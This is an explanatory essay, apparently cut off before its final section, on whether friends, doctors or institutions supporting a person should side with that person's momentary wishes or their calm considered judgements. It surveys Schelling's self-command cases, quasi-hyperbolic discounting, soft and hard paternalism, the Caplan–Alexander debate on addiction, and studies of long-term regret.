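# Which of a Person's Conflicting Preferences Should Others Support?

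## When do a person's preferences conflict over time, and what must a supporter decide?

People often want different things at different times. A man resolves in the morning to skip the wine at dinner, then orders a bottle that evening. A woman takes religious vows at twenty and finds at fifty that they mean nothing to her. A supporter is anyone who wants to help such a person, whether a friend, a doctor, an official, an institution or a machine, and who must decide which of the conflicting preferences to act on. This problem arises in moral philosophy, medical ethics and welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges whether a policy leaves people better or worse off.

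The economist Thomas Schelling collected cases in which people foresee the conflict and ask for help with it. He opened a lecture to the American Economic Association with the example of women who ask their obstetrician to withhold anaesthesia during delivery. According to David Henderson's *Thomas Schelling* on Econlib, some also ask that no nitrous oxide be available even if they change their minds. A woman asks for this because she thinks she may well change her mind.

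Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, imagined a patient allergic to anaesthetics who signs a request, before witnesses, that the surgeons keep operating however loudly the patient later begs them to stop. Schelling expected the surgeons to follow the signed request. They would be fairly safe, since by the time anyone could punish them, the pain would be over and the patient would again agree with the request and be grateful.

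The same lectures begin with a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has taken Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down as the ship's blacksmith approaches with a hot iron to cauterise the stump. Ahab pleads with them not to let it happen. He has signed nothing, and until the iron touches him he knows exactly what is happening and what will follow if nobody treats the wound.

Schelling at first sided with the sailors, as nearly everyone does, but he came to doubt his own confidence. It is easy to say "I would want you to hold me down" when you are not in pain. Suppose Ahab recovers and thanks the crew, who then tell him that the other leg needs burning as well. Would he take back his thanks, in case they think he wants it done again? Schelling tentatively concluded that he could not tell whether avoiding an hour of extreme pain matters more than staying alive, any more than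 he could weigh one man's agony against another man's life. He had taken sides by backing the Ahab who wants to live, and he asked of anyone in the sailors' position, "how do we decide which side we are on?"

### Three kinds of conflict

Many changes in what people want raise no such question. Schelling's test is whether a person who foresees a want makes room for it or tries to defeat it. A traveller who expects to feel like watching a film tonight normally books a hotel room with a television. Another traveller who expects the same feeling asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Changes caused by new information are a separate matter. A man who has sworn off cigarettes and then learns that he is terminally ill has a new reason to smoke, so his change of plan need not put him at odds with his earlier self.

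Where there is a real conflict, it comes in at least three kinds, and a supporter who mixes them up will probably reason badly.

The most familiar conflict is a temporary reversal under temptation. At breakfast a dieter wants to be thin, and at nine in the evening he wants cake. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) describes a smoker who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal, swearing never again to risk orphaning his children, and three hours later is out looking for an open shop. Because both preferences will return, a supporter can consider what the person will want once the temptation passes. A friend who is drunk tonight will be sober tomorrow and will want to know why nobody took the car keys.

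Unlike a temporary shift, a lasting preference change does not reverse. One example is religious conversion, which Schelling expressly left out of his subject. Similarly, a young adult who chooses sterilisation for convenience may badly want children fifteen years later. A supporter who holds such a person to the old preference cannot expect thanks later, because the person will still disagree with it.

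Some wishes arise only in an extreme state, such as severe pain or terror. Ahab's plea is one example, and the plea for gas in the delivery room is another. These wishes resemble temptation in that they fade when the state does, but unlike a craving for cake, the experience also teaches the person something. Schelling imagined asking a friend to make sure he dies under certain gruesome conditions, and to ignore any countermand. When the time comes, he pleads to live and argues, perhaps rightly, that the self who made the request "couldn't know what I know now".

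Schelling built an artificial case in which siding with the calm self looks easy. A man must undergo five minutes of intense pain, followed by another 25 unless he hits a button. If he hits it, the pain stops, but the procedure starts again the next day, and every day until he sits through the full 30 minutes. Many people would hit the button every time. By the sixth day they would have suffered as long as someone who sat through it on the first, and the procedure still wouldn't be over. Schelling says that he would want a friend to disconnect the button and would thank the friend afterwards. The case is easy because it only requires comparing amounts of pain, whereas Ahab's requires weighing pain against his life.

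Some people do not fit neatly into any of the three. Schelling describes a patient who pleads at night for an end to an unbearable existence, is relieved at midday that nobody took the plea seriously, and pleads again the next night. The patient may be pleading out of a gloom that always passes by morning, or may feel relieved at midday only because the agony is hard to remember. Schelling suspected that it was a mistake to look for the one genuine self, since "both selves can be authentic."

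A person-moment is a person as they are at one time, with the preferences they have then. The term does not imply that several people live in one body; Schelling mostly claimed only that people act as if two selves took turns in command. A momentary wish is what someone wants at the time of acting, often under temptation, pain or strong feeling. A considered judgement is what someone thinks best for themselves when calm, informed and reflecting. It resembles what philosophers call a person's better judgement, a verdict on which option is best all things considered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, "better" describes what the judgement is about, not how good the judgement is.

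People often form the earlier preference without careful thought. The smoker at the waste disposal, for example, swears off cigarettes in a fit of self-disgust. When someone has made a rash vow, breaking it later is sometimes the sensible choice.

### Paternalism, soft and hard

A supporter acts paternalistically when they interfere with a person's choice, for that person's own good, without the person's consent at the time. The obstetrician who refuses the gas is acting paternalistically by this definition, because the woman consented last month but does not consent now. Her earlier request may well justify the refusal.

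The supporter's motive matters too. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), the Harvard economist David Laibson discusses universities that set deadlines and ban laptops from lectures. A laptop ban can protect neighbours from distracting screens, but a lecturer could also do that by letting laptop users sit together where nobody else can see their screens. If the ban covers even those students, it must be partly for their own benefit. Real motives are often mixed. Schelling acknowledged that he preferred people near him to stay sober, which gave him a reason to side with the sober self that had nothing to do with what was good for the drinker.

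Philosophers, following Joel Feinberg, distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes only when a choice is not really voluntary, because the person is confused, misinformed or not in control of their actions. It also allows interference for long enough to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Schelling's example of someone freezing in the winter woods, drowsy, no longer feeling the cold and asking to be left alone, is a very clear case for soft paternalism. Hard paternalism overrides even informed, voluntary choices, as when a government bans a drug for adults who know the dangers and want it anyway.

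A second, independent distinction is between means paternalism, where the supporter accepts the person's goals but corrects how they pursue them, and ends paternalism, where the supporter replaces the goals. For example, hiding a smoker's cigarettes is means paternalism if the smoker wants above all to live to ninety. It is ends paternalism if the smoker has thought it over and would rather have the cigarettes than the extra years.

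Both distinctions are useful, but conflicts over time strain them. The sailors' conduct is soft paternalism only if Ahab's plea was not voluntary, yet Schelling insists that Ahab was "unmistakably all there" before the iron touched him. It is means paternalism only if Ahab's end was survival. Survival was his end the day before and would be again the day after, but when he pleaded, his overriding end was to avoid the iron. The distinction between means and ends works only if the person's goals are settled. When those goals differ from one moment to another, someone has to choose which moment's goals to use.

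### A formula for the reversal

Economists describe the temptation case in terms of discounting, which means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Paul Samuelson proposed the standard version in 1937, though he stressed how arbitrary its assumptions were. In this version, each period of delay multiplies a benefit's value by the same number, δ (delta), between zero and one.

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, show why a person who discounts in this way never reverses their preference. A person choosing between X one period from now and Y two periods from now compares δX with δ²Y. One period later, they compare X with δY. Both sides have been divided by δ, so they still prefer the same option.

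Almost any other pattern of discounting can produce time-inconsistent preferences, meaning preferences between two dated options that reverse as the dates approach, though the person learns nothing new. Robert Strotz worked this out in the mid-1950s. According to the psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Strotz was the first theorist to trace people's need to commit themselves in advance to this feature of discounting. In 1968 Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced a particularly simple form of it, for a different purpose: they were modelling generations, each of which favours itself over all its descendants. Laibson applied the form to a single person's saving in 1997, and it has been the workhorse ever since under the name of quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

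U₀ = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

U₀ is how good a whole stream of experiences looks from today, u₀ is the utility the person gets today, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities of later days. The formula adds β (beta), a number between zero and one that reduces the weight of every later day by the same proportion. If β equals 1, the formula is the same as the standard one.

Suppose β = 0.6 and, for simplicity, δ = 1, so there is no other discounting. A person can have 8 units of utility on day 10 or 12 units on day 11. From day 0 through day 9, both rewards lie in the future, so β shrinks both. The earlier one is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and the later one 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, so the person prefers to wait. On day 10, the smaller reward is immediate and counts in full, at 8, while the larger is still a day away and counts as 7.2, so the person takes the smaller one.

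The reversal depends on the sizes of the rewards. If the day-11 reward is 12 units, any day-10 reward between 7.2 and 12 units will produce a reversal. If the day-10 reward were only 7 units, the person would prefer to wait both in advance and on day 10, so a supporter would not have to choose between conflicting preferences.

Economists call people "naive" if they don't foresee this change in their preferences, and so keep planning to wait and failing to. "Sophisticated" people foresee it and look for a way to commit themselves to waiting. In the example, a sophisticated person on day 0 would accept any guaranteed reward above 8 units on day 11, even if it meant giving up nearly a third of the 12, because they know they will otherwise take the 8 on day 10. Schelling's real-world example was the Christmas savings accounts that American banks used to offer. Customers accepted having their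 deposits locked away until November, sometimes at a lower interest rate than an ordinary account paid, to keep themselves from spending the money early.

None of this shows which day's ranking is mistaken. One could read β as a bias towards the present that clouds the person's judgement on day 10, which would make the day-0 ranking correct. In the example, the day-0 ranking matches the one a person would reach with no discounting, but the formula doesn't establish that an undiscounted ranking is the correct one. One could equally say that on day 0 the person is too far away from the choice to feel what is at stake. Schelling raised this about the man who resolves in December to run three miles before breakfast. The man may have an unusually clear view of his health in old age, or he may have forgotten how unpleasant it is to spend half an hour every morning gasping for breath.

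Economists' usual definition of rationality does not settle the question either. Miller and Yampolskiy note that it requires a person's preferences to be complete and consistent at a given time, and their actions to satisfy those preferences. The day-0 person and the day-10 person both meet this definition. Schelling's *Coping Rationally with Lapses from Rationality* (1996) still treated the irrationality of giving in to temptation as a matter of dispute.

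The reversal may come from a single set of preferences. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) explain the same behaviour by assuming that a person's preferences stay the same but that the person finds tempting options a burden to have around. Such a person also avoids the hotel room with the television. The two models have different implications for welfare, and a supporter who sees only the reversal cannot easily tell which one applies.

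### What the supporter can do

The supporter can follow the earlier preference, as economists working on policy mostly do. Caliendo and Findley (2019), in *Commitment and welfare*, describe the standard approach as assuming that people are best off when they can commit to their initial goal. They partly justify this assumption by showing that in some well-studied examples, such as putting off an unpleasant task, commitment can leave a person's self at every point in time at least as well off as if each self did as it pleased. This is a good argument in those cases, but it will not apply everywhere. George (1998), in *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences*, argues that viewing a person as two selves justifies constraint only when the later self's ability to act rationally is clearly compromised.

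Schelling gives an example from his childhood of how siding with the earlier self can go wrong. After watching a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition, he resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket fewer than he needed. He made that decision every evening while he was warm, then woke in the night, cursed his earlier self, and was too cold to fetch the blanket. A parent who looked in at midnight and respected the earlier, more ambitious preference would leave the blanket where it was. Schelling never worked out whether his warm self was right. He was similarly unsure about people who starve themselves to look like film stars and occasionally give up and enjoy a good dinner with friends.

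Or the supporter can follow the present preference, since the person who has it is the one feeling the pain or hunger. This option looks best when the change is lasting and the earlier self won't return, and worst in the case of the man in the snow.

Weighing the two against each other, which sounds fairer, can justify paternalism even when a person's preferences don't conflict. Rasmusen (2012) points out that judging welfare by adding up a person's selves across time can have this result even if the person's discounting is orthodox. Suppose someone values tomorrow at nine tenths of today, and takes a pleasure worth 9.5 now that brings a harm of 10 tomorrow. They value that harm at 9 today, so they expect to gain half a unit. They would make the same choice however far in advance they were asked, so their preferences don't conflict over time. But a supporter who counts both days equally sees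 a loss of half a unit and a reason to step in.

Finally, the supporter can stand back, as the law has mostly done. In the America that Schelling described, people could check into a weight-loss farm but could not legally bind the management to keep them there once they asked to leave. Self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts, are written instructions that try to get round the law's reluctance to enforce such commitments. How neutral it is to stand back depends a good deal on when the supporter starts. Suppose a woman in labour asks for nitrous oxide. If it is in the delivery room and the staff simply do what she says, she gets it. But if they agreed a month ago, at her request, to keep it out of the room, there is nothing left for them to do when she asks for it, and her earlier preference prevails.

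## Why side with the person's considered judgement?

When a man who has sworn off drink asks for a whisky, most people who care about him side with his decision to quit. They might do so because he made that decision with a clear head and isn't thinking clearly now, or because he himself wishes he didn't want the whisky. Or they might think that he was considering his whole life when he decided to quit, and is now considering only the next half hour. People tend not to distinguish these reasons, since all three support refusing the drink here, but they are separate arguments that fail in different cases.

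### What a better-informed person would want

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time for anyone to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could seize the man without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. The philosopher Kalle Grill uses the case in *Respect for what?* to distinguish choices from preferences. The man chooses to cross, but Mill gives more weight to his preference not to fall into the river.

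Full-information theories apply the same idea to everything a person might want. On these theories, what is good for someone is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. (Economists do something similar, called preference purification, when they try to remove errors from people's choices.) In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", or bringing the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this. A smoker's desire for the next cigarette might not survive if he pictured emphysema every time he reached for the packet.

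Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard on his stomach. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, and the answer is clear fluids. He doesn't ask what the informed Lonnie would want for himself, because an informed person's own wants can be useless to an uninformed one. Someone who knows every street in a city doesn't want a map, but would want his lost self to buy one.

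In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Alex Voorhoeve discusses Richard Arneson's version of this view. Arneson measures a person's welfare by the preferences they would have on their own behalf after extended, calm deliberation with all the pertinent information and no errors of reasoning. Part of the appeal is that the state can stay neutral on whether art is better than money, because the good is "an empty basket" that each person fills for themselves.

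This gives a supporter only an indirect reason to side with calm judgement. People can be calm but badly informed, as Schelling's man may be when he resolves in December to run before breakfast. Full-information theories favour whichever preference is closer to what he would want if he knew everything, and sometimes that will be his preference to stay in bed.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that anyone could know everything relevant. Suppose a woman must compare very different lives, including life in an Amish community where she never learns what else the world has to offer. She could read accurate reports of each life, but she may lack the experience to understand them. If she instead lived each life in turn, she couldn't sample the Amish life properly, since part of what it is like is not knowing about the alternatives. Sobel considered wiping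 her memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. She would then have the memories of people with different tastes and values, and it isn't obvious that she could rank the lives from any single point of view. Sobel also worried that an adviser who had experienced so much might see an ordinary person's prospects the way healthy people see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

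Connie Rosati raised a related problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). How a life feels depends on the character of the person living it. A thick-skinned person and an easily hurt one would experience a career in politics very differently, and nobody can be both at once. An adviser who could appreciate every possible life from the inside would need a personality quite unlike that of the woman she is advising, and it is unclear why the woman should care what this stranger wants for her.

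Sobel's and Rosati's objections seriously weaken full information as a definition of a person's good, but they matter much less to a supporter deciding whether to give Lonnie milk. Lonnie needs one fact about dehydration, which he can learn without becoming a different person. Most conflicts between a momentary wish and a considered judgement are closer to his than to a choice between ways of life. The objections apply more strongly to lasting changes in preference. The woman who took religious vows at twenty and finds them meaningless at fifty is comparing ways of life.

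Idealisation might not remove the conflict when a person's preferences change lastingly. Voorhoeve imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would come to love banking and stop caring about art. His preferences are fully informed both before and after, and nobody has coerced or deceived him. Voorhoeve scores the outcome Paul considers best as 1 and the worst as 0, and scores any other outcome by the gamble between those two that Paul finds equally attractive. If he finds being a struggling artist exactly as attractive as an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, it scores 0.8. Life as a successful banker with a banker's values might score only 0.3 by his present standards, but 1 once he is a banker. More information won't resolve this conflict, because he is already fully informed at both times. Voorhoeve concludes that it would be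 better to measure welfare by a list of goods that people with different outlooks all recognise.

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks the more basic question of why informed desires should count rather than the ones people actually have. People usually want good conditions for a judgement because these help them get at some independent fact. They check the time on a working watch because a stopped one is a worse guide to the time. If some things are good for people whatever they want, informed desires might be a better guide to those things in the same way. But someone who thinks that desire is what makes things good can't give this reason, since on that view there is no independent fact to get at. Enoch suspected that philosophers appeal to informed desires mainly to avoid embarrassing results, such as milk being good for Lonnie.

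Sobel attacked full-information theories in 1994 but defended idealisation against Enoch in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). On his view, information matters because it shows whether a person really favours the thing in front of them. In Bernard Williams's example, a man wants to drink what he believes is gin but is actually petrol. Telling him the truth is a way to find out whether he wants what is actually in the glass, not a way to point him towards a good that exists apart from his desires. This is a convincing reason to correct false beliefs, but a less convincing reason to require Arneson's calm mood and extended deliberation. People facing temptation usually know the facts already, and a drinker can know exactly what is in the glass without being calm or deliberating.

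Chris Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, rejects idealisation altogether. He describes a smoker who knows that cigarettes cause cancer and spends a month fighting off intense cravings. At every moment the smoker does what he most wants, which is not to smoke, but he is miserable. If he then dies of an unrelated aneurysm, he would have been better off smoking. A full-information theorist can explain this by saying that he wouldn't have wanted to quit if he had known he was about to die. Heathwood instead distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks that only genuine attraction matters to welfare. The smoker was disposed not to smoke, but not smoking had no appeal for him. If Heathwood is right, a friend who helps him quit should do it for the sake of what he will enjoy in later years, because keeping the resolution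 does him no good in itself.

Grill takes a middle position, that people should respect both a person's choices and their preferences, and give extra weight to preferences that are informed and fit together. The person already has these preferences, so a supporter doesn't have to consult an imaginary adviser who has been both a banker and an Amish farmer. Grill thinks that even mistaken choices deserve some respect because they are still the person's own doing, just as someone who blamelessly knocks over a vase should probably still help pick up the pieces.

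### Desires a person wants to have

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives a reason for siding with the calm self that doesn't depend on anyone being misinformed. Frankfurt calls wanting a drug a first-order desire and wanting to be rid of that desire a second-order desire. He was most interested in second-order volitions, where someone wants a particular desire to move them to act. His example of a second-order desire that isn't a volition is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what a craving feels like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but doesn't want to take it.

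Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt thinks that if this addict takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. So a supporter who hides the drug is taking the addict's side. A willing addict is glad of his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded, so a supporter who hides his drug needs a different justification.

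Voorhoeve argues that it is important to have the preferences one wants to have. Being committed to art, or to a friend, involves wanting to go on caring about them. Someone who didn't mind what they valued would have no such commitments, and their life would have a direction only by chance.

Gary Watson replied to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are still only desires. If being a desire isn't enough to make an addict's craving represent his own view, it isn't enough for his desire to be rid of the craving either. A third-order desire that approves of the second-order one raises the same problem. Watson proposed that a person's own view is determined by what they value, meaning what they judge to be worth having or doing. A mother who feels a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, for example, sees no value at all in doing so.

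Frankfurt answered in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) that nobody needs an endless series of approvals, just as someone who has checked a sum and sees no reason to doubt the answer can stop checking. That deals with the regress, but it doesn't really explain why the point where a person stops should have authority over the craving. Watson conceded in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) that his own account also has a problem, because people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they don't judge best. A man might believe he ought to go to bed, yet stay up dancing without regret. It would be odd for a friend to drag him home on the grounds that he really wants to go to bed.

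### What people say and what they do

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks people too readily believe addicts who say they take the drug unwillingly. In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), he argued that most mental illnesses are extreme preferences rather than diseases that constrain people. On this view, an alcoholic values drinking more than his career or his family. If he says he regrets drinking, it may be because saying so helps him deflect blame.

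The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who has argued with Caplan about this since 2015, describes an alcoholic in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* who hits bottom, gets sober and attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. After one terrible day he binges, attempts suicide out of shame, survives, and goes back to the meetings. If all he really wanted was to drink, it would be absurd to attend meetings for three years just to hide it.

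In his 2020 reply, *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan uses his "Gun-to-the-Head Test". By this test, an alcoholic who stops drinking when someone points a gun at him was able to stop all along and preferred not to. Caplan also doubts that many people have a calm self in conflict with a tempted one. If they did, he thinks, a website like stickK, which sells commitment contracts, would be a tech giant and not "a rounding error".

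Caplan accepts that people can wish they had different preferences. In a post on Econlib, he bets that many alcoholics would press a button to eliminate their craving. He calls this wish a meta-preference, and thinks it is no evidence that their drinking isn't a preference.

In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, Alexander (2020) builds on that concession. He calls the preferences people want to have "goals" and the ones they would rather not have "urges". He imagines a machine that beams into Caplan's head an urge to slap himself in the face. Caplan doesn't enjoy the slapping or think it reasonable, but in practice he never resists the urge. He would presumably want to destroy the machine, and other people should help him, even though he could stop if someone held him at gunpoint.

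Alexander explains the gunpoint result with made-up numbers. Alice's desire to go to her child's wedding has strength 100, but a migraine gives her a desire of strength 200 to stay in her room, so she misses the wedding and is miserable. Her fear of death has strength 9,999, so she would go if someone held a gun to her head. A big enough threat outweighs both of her other preferences, so the gunpoint result doesn't help a friend decide which of them to support.

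Alexander has the stronger argument. The test shows at most that someone could act differently given an enormous incentive, and even that is a matter of degree. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander imagines a runner who normally gives up at 5 kilometres. When a demon threatens to kill him, he gets to 7.1 kilometres and collapses trying to reach 7.2. It would be strange to say that he merely preferred not to run the seventh kilometre but was unable to run the last hundred metres. A drinker might also badly want to be sober but doubt that a stickK wager would work, and many people did use the old Christmas savings accounts. Caplan is right that people sometimes profess aims for show, so a supporter should look at conduct as well as words, but that conduct includes attending meetings for three years.

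Some cases are harder for Alexander, including some he raises himself. Gay people in a traditional religious community may have strong desires that they don't endorse. Someone of normal weight may want to be as thin as a supermodel and resent her normal hunger. By Alexander's definitions, her hunger is an urge and the diet is her goal. He admits he has no perfect way to decide which unendorsed urges count as diseases, and says a liberal society should support people in achieving their own goals as they understand them. But a good friend would hesitate before helping this woman to eat less. The friend must be relying on a view about what is good for her, or on suspicion about how she came to want the diet, because respect for what she endorses would favor helping her.

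Alexander's position is easiest to defend when the person asks for help, as he says about 95% of psychiatric outpatients do. In *Scott Alexander on human decision-making*, Arnold Kling considers a drinker who wakes with a hangover and resolves never to get drunk again, but then at a party prefers to have another drink. Kling doesn't see a simple answer to whether someone else should nudge him into treatment, or do more than nudge.

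### The planner and the doers

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, an early version of an article they published in 1981, model a person as an organisation. It has one planner and a series of "doers", one for each period of life. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about its own enjoyment. The planner cares about how all the doers fare, and would like to:

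maximise V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T), subject to c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ Y

Here c₁ is spending in the first period, Z₁ is the enjoyment the first doer gets from it, and so on up to the last period, T. V is the planner's overall assessment and Y is the present value of the person's lifetime income. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all future income, spend everything and leave the later doers with nothing. The planner can impose rules, such as a ban on borrowing. It can also make the doers feel guilty, which reduces their spending but also their enjoyment of what they do spend.

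The case for siding with the planner is that only the planner takes every period into account. A supporter who backs today's doer ignores all the other days, while the planner has already counted today's enjoyment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its account of the work that won Thaler the economics prize, describes self-control problems as preventing people from carrying out their "optimal plans". By calling the plans optimal, the Academy assumes that they are the right ones.

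Shefrin and Thaler accept that someone has to make a value judgement about which preference is correct, and in their model the person makes it himself. They describe a man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time. If he shops at three and knows that he will change his mind, he has no reason to buy fish unless he thinks his afternoon preference is the correct one. Another man always orders too much in restaurants, because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen, but would order the right amount by phone in the afternoon. He has good reason to phone, since he regards his evening appetite as a bias.

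In *Are We One Self or Multiple Selves?*, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (1997) distinguishes a current self from a future-oriented self, much as Thaler and Shefrin do. He notes that they treat the planner as the rational one, like a rider on a horse, whereas he gives no self priority over the others. He also points out that people can be too concerned with the future. We might, for example, call someone who turns down a risky, exciting job for a dull, secure one excessively cautious, and in a sense too future-oriented.

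The model allows for this because it doesn't specify how the planner should weigh the periods. Suppose someone has 100 to spend over two periods, and enjoyment in each is the square root of spending. If both periods count equally, the best plan is to spend 50 in each, for a total enjoyment of about 14.1. An unrestrained doer spends everything at once and gets 10. A planner who cares three times as much about the later period spends 10 now and 90 later, for a total of about 12.6. That is still better than no planning, but this person would benefit from sometimes overruling the planner.

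Real people, unlike a planner who stands outside time, also make their plans on a particular evening, perhaps while hungover, or while warm in bed like the young Schelling giving up his blanket. Robert Strotz, whom Shefrin and Thaler quote, was happy to let people decide today how to divide their spending from a couple of years on, and worried only about decisions where something immediate was at stake. Distance does help, because someone dividing money between two far-off years isn't drawn towards either by an immediate pleasure. But a person can treat all future days impartially and still be too hard on themselves in planning every one of them.

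Even so, a supporter can't easily follow Posner completely, because not intervening usually lets one self win, as with the woman in labour.

### Regretting the sensible choice

In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Kivetz and Keinan found that people often don't look back with satisfaction on their calm, far-sighted choices. They argue that regret about resisting temptation grows with time, while guilt about giving in fades. This counts against the claim that far-sighted choices serve a whole life better, because if they did, people should be satisfied with them in hindsight.

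In the manuscript of *Repenting Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz report asking 63 people at an airport and in a city park to recall a past choice between work and pleasure. They randomly assigned whether each person recalled choosing work or pleasure, and whether the choice was from last week or at least five years ago. Each person then rated their current regret from 1 to 7. Among those who had chosen work, average regret was 2.0 for last week's decisions and 3.4 for the old ones. Among those who had chosen pleasure, it was 2.2 for last week's and 1.4 for the old ones. Guilt about choosing pleasure was also lower for old decisions, at 1.7 compared with 3.4 for last week's.

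Keinan and Kivetz also asked 69 students, a week after the winter break, about their regrets over either that break or the previous year's. The students rated statements such as "I should have traveled more" and "I should have studied more" on a five-point scale. Each group's score was its average rating for the hedonic regrets minus its average for the virtuous ones. Students thinking about the recent break scored −0.5, so on balance they wished they had been more virtuous. Those thinking about the previous year's scored 0.7, so on balance they wished they had enjoyed themselves more. Twenty-four alumni at a reunion, looking back forty years, leaned even further towards enjoyment.

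In another study, 124 students judged who would feel more regret, a person who had chosen chocolate cake or one who had chosen fruit salad. On a scale where 7 meant that the fruit salad eater would feel more regret, the average was 4.0 for a choice made yesterday, 4.6 for one made a year ago and 5.3 for one made five years ago. This is weaker evidence, since the students were guessing about strangers and few people probably still regret choosing fruit salad five years later.

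These studies are small and compare different people instead of following the same people over time. Someone who is asked to recall a decision from five years ago will probably remember an unusual one, such as working through a wedding, and forget the evenings they worked late and didn't mind. The alumni already know how their careers turned out, and those who failed their degrees may not go to reunions. Regret about old decisions to work was also fairly mild, at 3.4 out of 7. Keinan and Kivetz themselves expect that compulsive shoppers in extreme debt and longtime smokers who fall gravely ill will regret having indulged.

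Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec reported a related finding in 1994, that in the short run people regret what they did, and in the long run they regret what they failed to do. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a mixed result. Yeung and Feldman (2022) found the pattern in three studies, though more weakly, and failed to find it in another. Keinan and Kivetz argue that the difference between action and inaction doesn't explain their own results.

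Even if the results are right, they don't favour the momentary wish, because the conflict is between two considered judgements made at different distances from the choice. An alumnus wishing he had travelled more is as calm and reflective as a student resolving to study over the break. In *Remedying Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz report field experiments at a shopping mall and around Thanksgiving in which anticipating long-term regret led people to buy more pleasurable things and to spend more. So the same calm person may give a supporter different answers to "How will you feel about this tomorrow?" and "How will you feel about it in twenty years?"

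In *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure*, Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020) reject the assumption that self-control means giving up pleasure. They think people fail at self-control when they act against their more important long-term goals and expect to regret it. Suppose a man cares above all about being close to his children, but keeps working through their holidays, knowing he will probably regret it. On this account, he is failing at self-control, and a supporter who sides with his considered judgement should tell him to stop working.

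## Why side with what the person wants at the moment?

People mostly form considered judgements about pain when they aren't in any. Ahab might want the iron the day before and be thankful for it the week after, but he doesn't feel it on either day. Nobody would let a man volunteer his neighbour for a painful drug trial and keep the fee. The case for siding with the momentary wish is that the same rule should hold within a single life, so whoever bears a burden should have the say while they are bearing it.

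A man who volunteers himself for a drug trial, rather than being volunteered by someone else, collects the fee. That is a good reason to let people enter drug trials, but the fee comes later and doesn't make the worst part hurt any less.

A person in pain also knows how bad it is, which they could only guess at when planning. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Brian Tomasik (2006) suggests that someone's response during an event should count for more than their prediction beforehand or their memory afterwards. Tomasik, who writes mainly about the ethics of suffering, expects that most people would accept one second of torture for eternal bliss, but that they might change their minds during that second if the torture was bad enough.

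### Comparing one moment with another

Tomasik makes the argument in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He is defending negative utilitarianism, a family of views on which relieving suffering matters more than creating happiness or, in some versions, is all that matters. Critics object that these views override people's wishes, since they can imply that a life is bad on balance even though the person living it is glad to be alive.

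Tomasik's reply starts with a universe that contains one individual, who exists only briefly and prefers X to Y. X would plausibly be better. Now suppose there are two people, and Alice prefers X while Bob prefers Y. Anyone choosing between X and Y has to decide whose preference matters more. Tomasik thinks there is no neutral scale for comparing the two preferences, so the choice always involves a value judgement.

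But Bob's own preferences also change, sometimes from minute to minute. He may be glad to exist at one time and wish he didn't when he is in unbearable pain. Tomasik treats these as two person-moments, and argues that comparing them is as arbitrary as comparing Bob with Alice. A supporter who favours Bob's calm moments is therefore taking a side. Someone who sides with the agonised moments gives suffering "extra" weight only if there was a normal weight to begin with. One could equally say that the supporter of the calm moments gives extra weight to happiness.

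This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that siding with the calm Bob simply respects his wishes, but it doesn't show that others should side with the agonised Bob instead. The lack of a neutral scale counts equally against both sides. Taken strictly, it would stop a supporter from saying that a smoker's wish to see his children grow up matters more than his wish for a cigarette, and few people would accept that. Some comparisons within a life are easy, like the one facing Schelling's man with the button that stops the pain.

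Giving priority to what people want in moments of agony needs its own defence, and Tomasik defends it mostly by appealing to how bad extreme suffering is. He doesn't think it's a tragedy when someone who is happy overall to be alive feels a pinprick. He is moved instead by cases where people suffer so badly that they wish the world had never existed.

### The worst half minute

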